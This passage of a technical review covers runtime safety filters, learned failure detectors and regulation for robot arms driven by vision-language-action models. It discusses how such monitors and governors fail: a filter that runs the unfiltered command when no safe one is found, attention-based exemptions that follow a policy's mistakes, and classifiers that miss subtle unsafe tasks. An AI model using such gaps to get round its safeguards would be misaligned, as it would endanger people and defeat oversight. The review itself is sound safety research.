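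VLPSA also has to identify what the arm may touch, so that it can erase those objects, here the banana and the bowl, from its map. In a handover it would have to erase the person's hand, which would remove the hand's protection just when contact is most likely. Contact with people therefore still requires energy limits like those in SARA shield.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of the task. Agarwal and Raghunathan track the obstacle through the camera images and move its ellipsoid with it. They tested this in six simulated conditions, and the obstacle moved at 5 centimetres per second in five of them. Averaged over the six, collisions occurred in 65.6% of episodes without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with their filter. The robot finished its task without a collision in 29.4%, 44.9% and 50.4% of episodes respectively, but the difference between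 the two filters on this measure was not statistically significant.

They also tested their filter on a small real arm while someone carried an obstacle across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 without.

This filter updates the obstacle's position but does not account for its speed, the $w$ in the earlier formula. If an obstacle keeps approaching at speed $w$, an arm that obeys $v \le \alpha h$ can end up as far as $w/\alpha$ inside the margin. With the filter's $\alpha$ of 10 per second, that distance is only half a centimetre for the obstacles in the simulation, but it is 16 centimetres for a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second, the speed SARA shield allows for.

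A bigger weakness is that when the optimiser can't find a command that satisfies every constraint, the filter logs the problem and executes the VLA's original command. The arm therefore loses its protection in the situations that are hardest to make safe. Agarwal and Raghunathan accept that the filter needs a safe fallback, and they describe the filter's effect on collisions as an empirical result rather than a guarantee.

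### Reading the target from the policy

To follow moving obstacles, a filter must also track which object is the target, since this changes during a task. The arm may first reach for a bowl and then for the cabinet where the bowl belongs. Asking a vision-language model at every step would be too slow. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker source, the VLA's own attention heads, which are components that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. In π0.5, one head reliably gives most weight to the object the arm is about to approach.

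The KNOWS filter exempts that object and treats every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it exempts nothing. Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, mostly to find the objects in the image, and just fits into the 50-millisecond control cycle. If there is no safe command, the filter stops the arm.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that receives the obstacle's true position at the start and never updates it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the collision rates were:

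| Filter | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| True position at the start, never updated | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

The filter that used an outdated obstacle position was almost useless once the obstacle moved. KNOWS did equally well whether or not the obstacle moved, although it protects only the gripper.

But KNOWS weakens the separation between policy and governor that justified having a governor. If the VLA heads for the wrong object, the attention head will probably point to that object too, and the filter will exempt it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLAs for *LIBERO-Safety* and report that the models often grasped the wrong object when several looked alike. Mistaking one bowl for another does little harm, but mistaking a person's hand for the cup next to it could injure them. A designer could keep the speed of the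 attention method and reduce this risk with a fixed list of things that the filter never exempts, such as people and knives.

### From meaning to geometry

All these filters define harm as touching something other than the target, but many household rules depend on what objects mean to people. For example, a robot shouldn't carry a glass of water over a laptop, even if nothing touches the laptop. *VLPSA* and AEGIS would both let the glass pass just above it.

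Brunke and colleagues turned rules of this kind into limits on movement in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024). According to Park and colleagues, their filter enforces semantic constraints with control barrier functions and leaves the policy unchanged. The translation is easy to see for the laptop. If the centre of the laptop is at $(x_0, y_0)$ on the table and a circle of radius $r$ covers it with some room to spare, a suitable barrier function for a glass at $(x, y)$ is

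$$h = \sqrt{(x - x_0)^2 + (y - y_0)^2} - r.$$

The height of the glass doesn't appear in the formula, so the forbidden region is a column above the laptop, and lifting the glass higher doesn't help. As before, with 10 centimetres between the glass and the column and a rate of 2 per second, the glass may approach at up to 0.20 metres per second. When the glass is empty, the governor can drop the rule.

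This method works for any rule that keeps one kind of object away from another. For example, it could set a forbidden region around a child whenever the robot's arm is holding a bottle of pills. The method doesn't help when the right action depends on purpose or consent rather than position.

The barrier function can guarantee only that the glass stays out of the column. Another model has to identify the laptop, detect that the glass is full and infer that a spill could damage the laptop. Cui and colleagues tested a related ability by giving two robot foundation models an image and an instruction and asking whether the action was safe. The models refused 80% and 56% of openly malicious instructions, but only 20% and 36% of those where the danger was subtle. It is therefore safer to start with rules that people write in advance than to rely on a model to detect dangers.

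### The case for training safety into the policy

The alternative to filtering is to train a policy that doesn't propose unsafe movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeVLA*. They specified what counts as unsafe, deliberately provoked a wide range of unsafe behaviour, and then used reinforcement learning to train the VLA against it. The underlying framework, a constrained Markov decision process, looks for the policy that solves

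$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{safety cost}] \le b,$$

where the designer sets the limit $b$.

SafeVLA reduced the safety-violation score by 83.58% and raised task performance by 3.85% on tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, according to a summary by PaperNotes. The learned constraints also carry over to unfamiliar scenes and tasks, according to the *SafeVLA* preprint (2025). *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a further average reduction of 57% over SafeVLA, along with higher task success, on five benchmarks. It learns to estimate which states are still safe, much like the latent-space governor of Nakamura and colleagues, but uses the estimate during training. The policy pursues its task in safe states and practises recovery near unsafe ones.

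Training has advantages over filtering. The policy can learn to avoid any harm that can be scored, including harms that can't be modeled as an ellipsoid. It can also learn to take a safe route from the start, whereas a barrier function reacts only when the arm is already close to the obstacle. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a VLA on safety costs predicted by a video model, similarly says that runtime interventions don't teach the policy about long-term costs.

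Hu and colleagues reply that retraining is expensive, needs safe real-world data that is laborious to collect, and is hard to apply to existing VLAs. Their main objection is that training treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour in an unfamiliar scene depends on how well the policy generalises. The formula supports this objection because it limits only the average cost. An average of 1 per episode can mean a slight bump every time or a disaster with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100.

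*LIBERO-Safety* gives some idea of how safely a policy can act when it learns only from safe examples. Cui and colleagues used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, trained eight VLAs on them, and ended each test episode at the first safety violation. The best model, π0.5, completed between 51% and 59% of the tasks in which it had to avoid a hand holding an object. The motion planner, which knew the exact position of everything, completed 87% of the hardest of these tasks without collisions.

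Increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 reduced π0.5's collision rate in those hardest tasks only from 12.7% to 10.0%. If each figure comes from 150 episodes, as in the main experiments, that is 19 collisions compared with 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The policy took the direct route when the experimenters removed the obstacles, so it hadn't simply memorised its detours. But rearranging the objects in another group of tasks raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%.

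Hu and colleagues are right that none of this is a guarantee, but their own guarantee fails when the camera-based estimate of the obstacle is wrong. In an unfamiliar kitchen, both approaches therefore depend on a neural network that has to generalise. The filter's advantage is that finding an obstacle is easier than choosing every movement, and engineers can test its network separately.

### Policies that a filter has pushed off course

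When a filter changes the arm's path, the arm reaches positions that never occurred in the policy's demonstrations, and the policy may fail to continue the task. Hu and colleagues noticed this with AEGIS, which sometimes lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height where π0.5 behaved erratically. Governors that only slow the arm along its planned path, like that of Römer and colleagues, avoid this problem, but they can't get the arm around an obstacle that stays in the way.

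Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. They trained π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task and used a filter that follows the AEGIS design. In some versions, 150 of the demonstrations either took varied paths through empty space or went over and around an obstacle. Each figure is the share of 20 attempts in which the robot completed the task.

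| Task and policy | Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | Ordinary demonstrations, filter | Varied paths, filter | Paths around obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every attempt without the filter, including those in which it completed the task, and in none with it. But with the filter, π0.5 was almost unable to complete the task until it had been trained on other ways of doing it.

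There were no collisions, although a filter of the same design failed in about 30% of SafeLIBERO episodes. This is probably because these scenes met the filter's assumptions. There was one obstacle, in plain view and directly in the gripper's path, so the filter was unlikely to guard the wrong object.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states the robot visits under the filter. The proof assumes that the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the old ones, which is most of its conclusion. It also treats the visited states as fixed, although a retrained policy will visit different ones. The experiments are better evidence. With the same number of demonstrations, success rose when they showed more ways around the obstacle. The skill also carried over between tasks. π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 5% of attempts when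 all its demonstrations were ordinary, and in 65% when half were ordinary drawer demonstrations and half showed ways around an obstacle in the sponge task.

A company that updates its VLA would therefore need to check that the new version can still work under the filter's corrections, even though the safety argument stays the same.

π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80% of attempts after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

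## SAFE and alarms with calibrated thresholds

A safety filter works only if someone has defined the harm in advance, usually as a distance. A failure detector instead learns from recorded runs to recognize when a policy is failing at its task, for instance when the arm misses a grasp or freezes. It then raises an alarm so that the robot can stop or ask for help. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for VLAs, which they say complete 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. They set the alarm threshold from data, using a method that limits false alarms without estimating how harmful each error would be.

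### Reading failure from a policy's features

Before a VLA outputs a movement, it computes a long list of numbers called internal features. Gu and colleagues plotted these features for the VLA π0-FAST on ten long simulated tasks. The features from failing runs gathered in one region of the plot, whatever the task. In one run, the features entered that region when the arm dropped a pot.

SAFE turns the features into a failure score with a small neural network. One version (SAFE-MLP) scores each step separately and adds up the results:

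$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $e_\tau$ is the list of features at step $\tau$, $g$ is a two-layer network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. If the first 20 steps score 0.1 each and the next five score 0.8 each, the total climbs from 2 to 6 in those five steps. The other version (SAFE-LSTM) uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each of the VLA's decisions.

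For training, people label each run only as a success or failure, and failure means the robot did not complete the task. When the score crosses the threshold, the robot abandons the task or a person takes over. SAFE therefore supplies a governor's monitor and threshold and leaves the fallback to the designer.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which ranks new cases against a sample of old ones. Suppose a robot arm has completed 50 runs successfully and the designer will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The designer notes the highest score in each run and sorts these 50 maxima from smallest to largest. With $n$ runs and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the maximum in position

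$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 51 \times 0.9 \rceil = 46.$$

If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in a ranking of all 51 runs. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in one of the top five places, above the 46th smallest of the old maxima. The probability is 5/51, or 9.8%, and doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how well the detector works.

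With $n$ successful runs, the lowest possible target is $1/(n+1)$, so stricter targets need more runs. Fifty runs can support a target of about 2%, with the threshold set at the highest of the 50 maxima. A target of 0.1% would require 999 runs.

The designer has to rank whole runs because a detector gets many chances to be wrong. At ten checks a second, a one-minute task involves 600 checks. If each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one during the run is

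$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\%.$$

Real checks aren't independent, since a score changes little in a tenth of a second, so the true figure is probably lower. To calculate that figure, a designer who calibrated single checks would have to know how the scores are related. Ranking each run's maximum score avoids the problem, because a run has a false alarm exactly when its maximum crosses the threshold.

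SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run. A score that adds up over time rises even when everything is going well, so a constant threshold that is high enough for the end of a task is too high to catch an early failure. The threshold is therefore

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. In the simplest version the margin is constant. The designer ranks runs by how far they ever rise above the average curve, and the same rule picks the margin. If the average is 2 after ten seconds and 6 after thirty, a margin of 1.5 puts the threshold at 3.5 and then at 7.5.

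### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is

$$P\big(s_t > \delta_t \text{ at any time} \mid \text{the run succeeds}\big) \le \alpha.$$

The false-alarm guarantee holds if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities. The guaranteed rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 50 calibration runs and a 10% target, the true false-alarm rate would be between 3% and 19% for 95% of such sets.

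The guarantee does not limit how many failures a detector can miss. A detector that outputs one random number per run would satisfy it while catching only about 10% of failures.

It also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the band, one can declare a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. If 1 run in 20 fails, and the detector catches 80% of failures but also raises an alarm on 10% of successful runs, only about 30% of its alarms are correct.

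A new task breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones in five settings. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two settings and exceeded it in the other three. Even for familiar tasks, the guarantee is slightly weaker than it looks, because Gu and colleagues used the same runs both to choose the detector's settings and to calibrate its threshold.

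### SAFE in simulation and on a real arm

The simulated tests used three VLAs on LIBERO-10, the ten long tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, and a copy of the π0 model on eight tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. The real tests used a Franka research arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a knife on a plate, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. Gu and colleagues kept some tasks out of the training data in every setting.

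In LIBERO, the simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longest. A detector that merely counted seconds would therefore look perfect. To avoid this, SAFE compared scores at the length of the shortest run for each task.

The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. A coin toss would get 50.

| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks | Best rival method, new tasks |
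|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Copy of π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 | 60.3 |

The two methods that outperformed SAFE-MLP have to sample ten actions at every step, which makes the VLAs 1.5 to 2.2 times slower. No other single method did as well as SAFE-MLP across the simulated settings.

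The most worrying result came from the real arm, where SAFE ranked a failed run above a successful one only 64% of the time on new tasks. That is too weak for a governor that has to act on single runs. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. When they plotted the features from the real arm, successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart.

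### Calibrating for clutter and rewording

Besides giving a robot new tasks, a household might move the lamp, leave toys on the table or phrase a request differently. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They reran policies with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, and added these runs to the training and calibration data. They then tested the detector under further changes, which on the real arm included new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

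SAFE reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

| Setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. With π0 on the real arm, though, both scored lower than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule would be useless as a governor, and it scores well here because many of the test runs failed, about 58% judging by its F1. The figures are averages over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%, most of which nobody would choose for a real robot.

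Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the additional runs do not restore the guarantee. If half the calibration runs take place at a tidy table and half at a cluttered one, a 10% target could mean 2% false alarms at the tidy table and 18% at the cluttered one. A family whose table is always cluttered would then have the 18% false-alarm rate. Calibrating each condition separately would solve this for conditions the designer has thought of, but it multiplies the number of runs needed. For π0 on the real arm, the team had at most 23 successful calibration runs, too few to support any target below about 4%.

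Simulation can supply part of the data. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one trained and calibrated on only the smaller set of real runs.

### When does a failure begin?

A governor needs a signal for when to act as well as a prediction of whether the run will fail. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, SAFE raised the alarm for 40% of failures after the first step, when the arm had barely moved. An alarm that early predicts failure from the scene and the instruction. It could justify refusing the task, but it doesn't indicate when to brake.

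Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, attribute the problem to SAFE's training labels. These label every step of a failed run as a failure, even the steps the arm performed correctly before it dropped a cup. They reviewed 500 simulated runs for each of three VLAs and marked when the robot first clearly strayed from its task and when it recovered, if it did.

Labelling at this level of detail is slow, so FailureSpot learns in two stages. It first trains on rough signals computed automatically from the VLA's output, namely how large the planned movements are and how much consecutive plans disagree. People then label the runs the detector is least certain about, up to 15% of the total.

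On unfamiliar tasks, the matching version of FailureSpot distinguished failing steps from normal ones better than SAFE-MLP did for π0 (90.5 versus 76.6) and π0-FAST (85.8 versus 81.9), on the same scale as before, where 50 is chance. FailureSpot brought no gain for OpenVLA, where its better version scored 66.5 and the better version of SAFE scored 67.7. Ma and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation.

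The detector's performance depended mostly on the human labels. With the rough signals alone, the same detector scored 30.7 for π0, much worse than chance. One likely reason is that the combined signal grows with the size of the movements. This suits π0-FAST, which tends to fail by swinging about, but π0 usually fails by repeatedly reaching for an object and missing.

These labels also show that what counts as a false alarm is ambiguous. If an arm drops a glass, picks it up and finishes the task, an alarm at the moment of the drop is correct by FailureSpot's definition but false by SAFE's, because SAFE defines the run as a success.

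### Detectors that need no failures

Recording failures on a real arm takes time and can break things. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, therefore use two scores that need only normal data. The first measures how unusual the VLA's current features $f$ are compared with those from its training data, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu).$$

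For a single feature, the first score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, so a value three standard deviations out scores 9. The second score compares overlapping plans. A VLA typically plans a second or so ahead, carries out the first part and plans again. If one plan puts the gripper to the left of a plate and the next puts it to the right, the score rises, and it stays high only if the disagreement persists.

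The robot raises an alarm when either score crosses its own constant threshold. Seligmann and colleagues chose constant thresholds, as in the example with 50 runs, because a time-varying band doesn't suit tasks whose length varies a lot. If each threshold allows false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the two together may allow them in up to 20%, so a designer who wants 10% overall should aim for 5% each.

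They tested the method on six real tasks with two VLAs and roughly 80 runs per policy. Their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, has a maximum of 1 and is higher for detectors that catch many failures with few false alarms. The combined detector scored 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5. It was more dependable across tasks than either score alone, but combining the scores sometimes lowered performance. In a kitchen task with π0.5, the comparison of plans alone scored 0.99 and the combined detector scored 0.74.

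Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans then look normal. They also say nobody should rely on VLA-FAIL alone around people.

### Fast computation and early detection

A robot that has stopped too soon is easier to spot by its lack of progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear formula to read from π0.5's features what fraction of the task remains, using only successful runs. If successful runs last $\bar{T}$ seconds on average, the score at time $t$ is

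$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\right),$$

where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the fraction that the formula reads. Ten seconds into a task that usually takes 20, half should remain. If the reading is 0.8, the robot is behind schedule by 0.3.

The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 0.12 for SAFE-MLP and 550 for a monitor based on a large vision-language model. The advantage over SAFE makes no practical difference, since π0.5 took 77 milliseconds per plan in Seligmann and colleagues' tests. The wait for the first sign of trouble matters more. The table shows how many failures each detector had caught by each point in simulated runs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

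| Detector | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

On average, Progress Probes detected a failure 60% of the way through the run, and SAFE-LSTM detected one 53% of the way through. In a 20-second task, those detections would come after about 12 and 11 seconds, far too late to protect a hand.

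On a real arm, Progress Probes did well at most of six tasks, including moving an open bag of sweets without spilling any. It failed at pouring coffee beans, where it scored 0.26 at distinguishing failing moments from normal ones (0.5 is chance). Oddly, versions that had never trained on pouring scored 0.84. With only 20 runs per task, neither figure is reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill can happen by chance while the arm moves normally, and that a few beans are too small in the image to change the features.

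A schedule also conflicts with other governors. If a shield slows the arm because someone is near, the robot falls behind schedule and the probe may report a failure. To use both, a designer would have to measure time by how far the arm has moved along its path instead of by the clock.

### Is the alarm worth acting on?

All these tests measure whether alarms are correct. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether acting on them improves the outcome. A correct alarm can come too late, and acting on a false one can ruin a run that would have succeeded.

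RESCUE replays runs in a simulator to estimate the chance of saving an attempt from a given moment. During each run, it saves the complete state of the robot and the policy every eight or ten steps. It later restores each saved state and tries two responses several times, with slight random disturbances. In one, the policy continues. In the other, the arm freezes, lowers and releases anything it seems to be holding, and retracts before the policy tries again. The chance of saving the attempt is a cautious estimate of the share of replays that succeed. In one failed run, it was still at least 50% at step 48 but below 50% at step 56.

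Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded 1,562 runs by two VLAs, of which 262 failed, and replayed 128,340 continuations. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. In 14 of these failures, continuing had at least an even chance of success at some point in the run. The number rose to 34 when the recovery manoeuvre was also an option. In the other 32, neither response would have had an even chance, even with a perfectly timed alarm. In some other conditions, the manoeuvre made success less likely.

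The robot can also give up and start again, which saves time if the attempt was doomed and wastes it otherwise. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which the two effects cancel. With all costs in seconds, their formula becomes

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,(T_f - t_d)}{R + t_{\text{fa}} - T_s + C}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail and $d$ the share of those failures that the detector catches. A failed run lasts $T_f$ seconds without an alarm, and an alarm ends it after $t_d$ seconds. A false alarm comes after $t_{\text{fa}}$ seconds in a run that would have succeeded after $T_s$ seconds. Resetting takes $R$ seconds, and $C$ is the average time to complete a task without any detector, including retries.

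A hypothetical robot fails 1 run in 20. It succeeds in 30 seconds, gives up after 60 and needs another 60 to reset, so $C$ is about 36 seconds. If false alarms come after 15 seconds, a detector that spots every failure immediately saves time only if its false-alarm rate is below 3.9%. For a more realistic detector that catches 70% of failures after 30 seconds, the limit is 1.4%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found limits of the same size for their VLAs. Even an ideal detector's alarms would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%, so the usual targets of 5% or 10% are too high for this response. One simple monitor, which counted the steps since the gripper last moved noticeably, had a nominal target of 5%. Acting on its alarms took 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring them. The monitors, which included a version of SAFE, passed in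 61 of 75 verdicts based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but in none of the 15 that compared resets per completed task with never intervening.

These limits assume mild failures. Every failed run in the study ended by running out of time, and the model behind the limits counts only time and resets, so it leaves out worse failures such as dropping a glass. If each failure of the invented robot also did damage worth ten minutes of someone's time, and a caught failure did none, the realistic detector's limit would be false alarms in about 21% of successful runs. The alarm would have to come before the damage, and stopping would have to prevent it. RESCUE's method of replaying a moment with different responses could test both conditions in a simulator that modelled the damage.

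### A failed task is not the same as a harmful one

The labels behind these detectors record whether the robot completed its task, not whether its actions were safe. The detectors will therefore raise no alarm when a robot hands a child a bottle of pills with smooth movements, familiar features and perfect timing, but they may raise one each time it fails to grasp a sponge, even if nobody is in danger.

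Calibrating a detector on successful runs can even lead it to classify harmful behavior as normal. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, an arm without a safety filter hit an obstacle in every attempt and still completed its task in up to 70% of them. A detector calibrated on those completed runs with a 10% false-alarm target would raise no alarm in about 90% of similar runs, despite the collisions.

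The obvious remedy is to label runs by harm instead of success and train the same kind of detector on them. Conformal prediction could then limit misses. With 50 recorded harmful runs, the designer would take the highest score each run reached while there was still time to stop it, and set the threshold at the fifth smallest of these scores. The probability that the next harmful run fails to reach the threshold in time would be at most 5/51, under the same assumption of exchangeability. The threshold would also determine the false-alarm rate.

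For serious injuries, a miss rate of 10% is far too high, and calibrating the alarm to a rate of 0.1% would take 999 harmful runs. Nobody can collect those runs with people, so they would have to come from simulations or crash-test dummies. The designer would then need to show that harm in a real kitchen produces the same scores.

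## What standards and EU law require of an override

Engineers who certify industrial robots measure reliability in dangerous failures per hour, a unit not used for any of the detectors and classifiers described so far. A company that sells a robot arm with a learned governor has to account for both dangerous failures per hour and error rates, because the governor's hardware can break and its decisions can be wrong.

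### The safety functions of an industrial arm

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper and the surroundings.

Both parts deal with safety functions, each of which does one protective job. A protective stop halts the arm when, for example, someone steps through a light curtain. Speed monitoring stops the arm if its measured speed exceeds a limit. These are the simplest governors, each with one sensor reading, one threshold and one fallback.

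The previous edition required all safety-related control functions to meet performance level d and category 3, which means that no single fault may disable the function. IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for certifying machines, reports that the 2025 edition has largely dropped this blanket rule. A non-binding annex to Part 2 now assigns a level to almost every safety function of a robot installation. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new Part 1 divides robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements and describes how to test the maximum force of a Class I robot.

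Part 1 doesn't cover kitchen or care robots, because ISO excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Designers of these robots can still use Part 1's methods, but compliance wouldn't show that a robot is safe around toddlers.

### Failures per hour and errors per decision

Another standard, ISO 13849-1, defines the performance levels by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

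| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |

A dangerous failure is a fault that prevents the function from working when someone needs it, such as a relay that sticks and leaves the motors on. At the upper limit of level d, one happens on average every million hours, or about every 114 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 arms that each ran 2,000 hours a year would average two a year. Meeting the failure rate isn't enough to reach level d, because the standard also has requirements for the design of the circuits and software.

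These figures don't cover most of what can go wrong with a learned monitor. They exclude cases where a classifier approves a harmful task even though every component is working correctly. They also exclude false alarms, because stopping the arm needlessly counts as a safe failure.

The two units can still be compared by counting the harmful tasks that get through. If the robot receives $r$ harmful tasks per hour and the governor misses a share $m$ of them, the rate is

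$$\lambda = r\,m.$$

The classifier of task descriptions from March 2026 missed 33% of unsafe items. To convert that figure, assume that:

- the classifier misses the same share of a robot's unsafe tasks as it did of unsafe stories;
- the household gives the robot 50 tasks a day, and 1 in 100 is unsafe;
- nobody rewords and retries a refused task;
- no other layer stops a task that the classifier has approved;
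- every hour of the day counts, including those when the arm is idle.

Then $r$ is 0.5 per day, or 0.021 per hour, and

$$\lambda = 0.021 \times 0.33 \approx 0.007 \text{ per hour},$$

which is one harmful task about every six days. That is nearly 7,000 times the upper limit of level d. To reach the limit, the classifier could miss only one in about 21,000 unsafe tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 62,000 unsafe tasks without a single miss, and the household would need more than 300 years to produce them.

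The comparison somewhat overstates how much worse the classifier is, because each of its misses affects only one decision, whereas a broken circuit stays broken until someone notices. If that took two weeks, seven unsafe tasks would get through for each hardware failure, and the ratio would fall to about 1,000. A second layer such as SARA shield would also prevent some of the resulting injuries, but not those involving pills.

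For a monitor that checks the arm continuously, $r$ is the number of dangerous situations per hour, and $m$ is the chance that the monitor fails to detect a given situation in time to act.

### Which governors the law covers

In the EU, the rules for a robot arm will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

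The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A safety component is a part, possibly pure software, that performs such a function, is sold separately, and endangers people if it fails. The technical annex defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health. A governor that keeps a robot arm from handing pills to a child therefore plausibly performs a safety function. A governor that protects a patient's dignity or privacy probably doesn't, and neither does a filter that protects only objects, such as a vase.

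BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design first published in 2016, addresses those other harms. It extends the usual method of risk assessment to ethical hazards, such as a robot that deceives people or makes them too dependent on it. The designer identifies each hazard, assesses the risk and chooses a measure against it. BS 8611 is guidance, and it doesn't set a threshold or a failure rate for a governor.

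The Machinery Regulation contains one requirement that goes beyond preventing injury. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. Arkin's governor reports the rule behind each refusal, so it would meet this requirement more easily than a classifier that outputs only a score.

The regulation exempts some of the robots in this field. It doesn't apply to machinery specially designed for military use, research machinery for temporary use in laboratories, or household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. The text doesn't make clear whether a general-purpose kitchen arm is a household appliance, and the answer could decide whether any of the following duties apply to it.

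### Fixed rules, frozen classifiers and governors that learn

The strictest procedure applies to safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The body can examine a sample of the product, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit. In the preamble, the European Union justifies this requirement on the grounds that these systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected.

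| Governor | Sold separately | Built into the arm by its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Self-assessment, unless it belongs to a listed category, such as logic units or devices that detect people, and doesn't fully follow suitable harmonised standards; it then needs a notified body | Self-assessment, unless the arm belongs to another listed category |
| Frozen classifier | Unclear | Unclear |
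| Governor that keeps learning | Notified body | Notified body, for the governor only |

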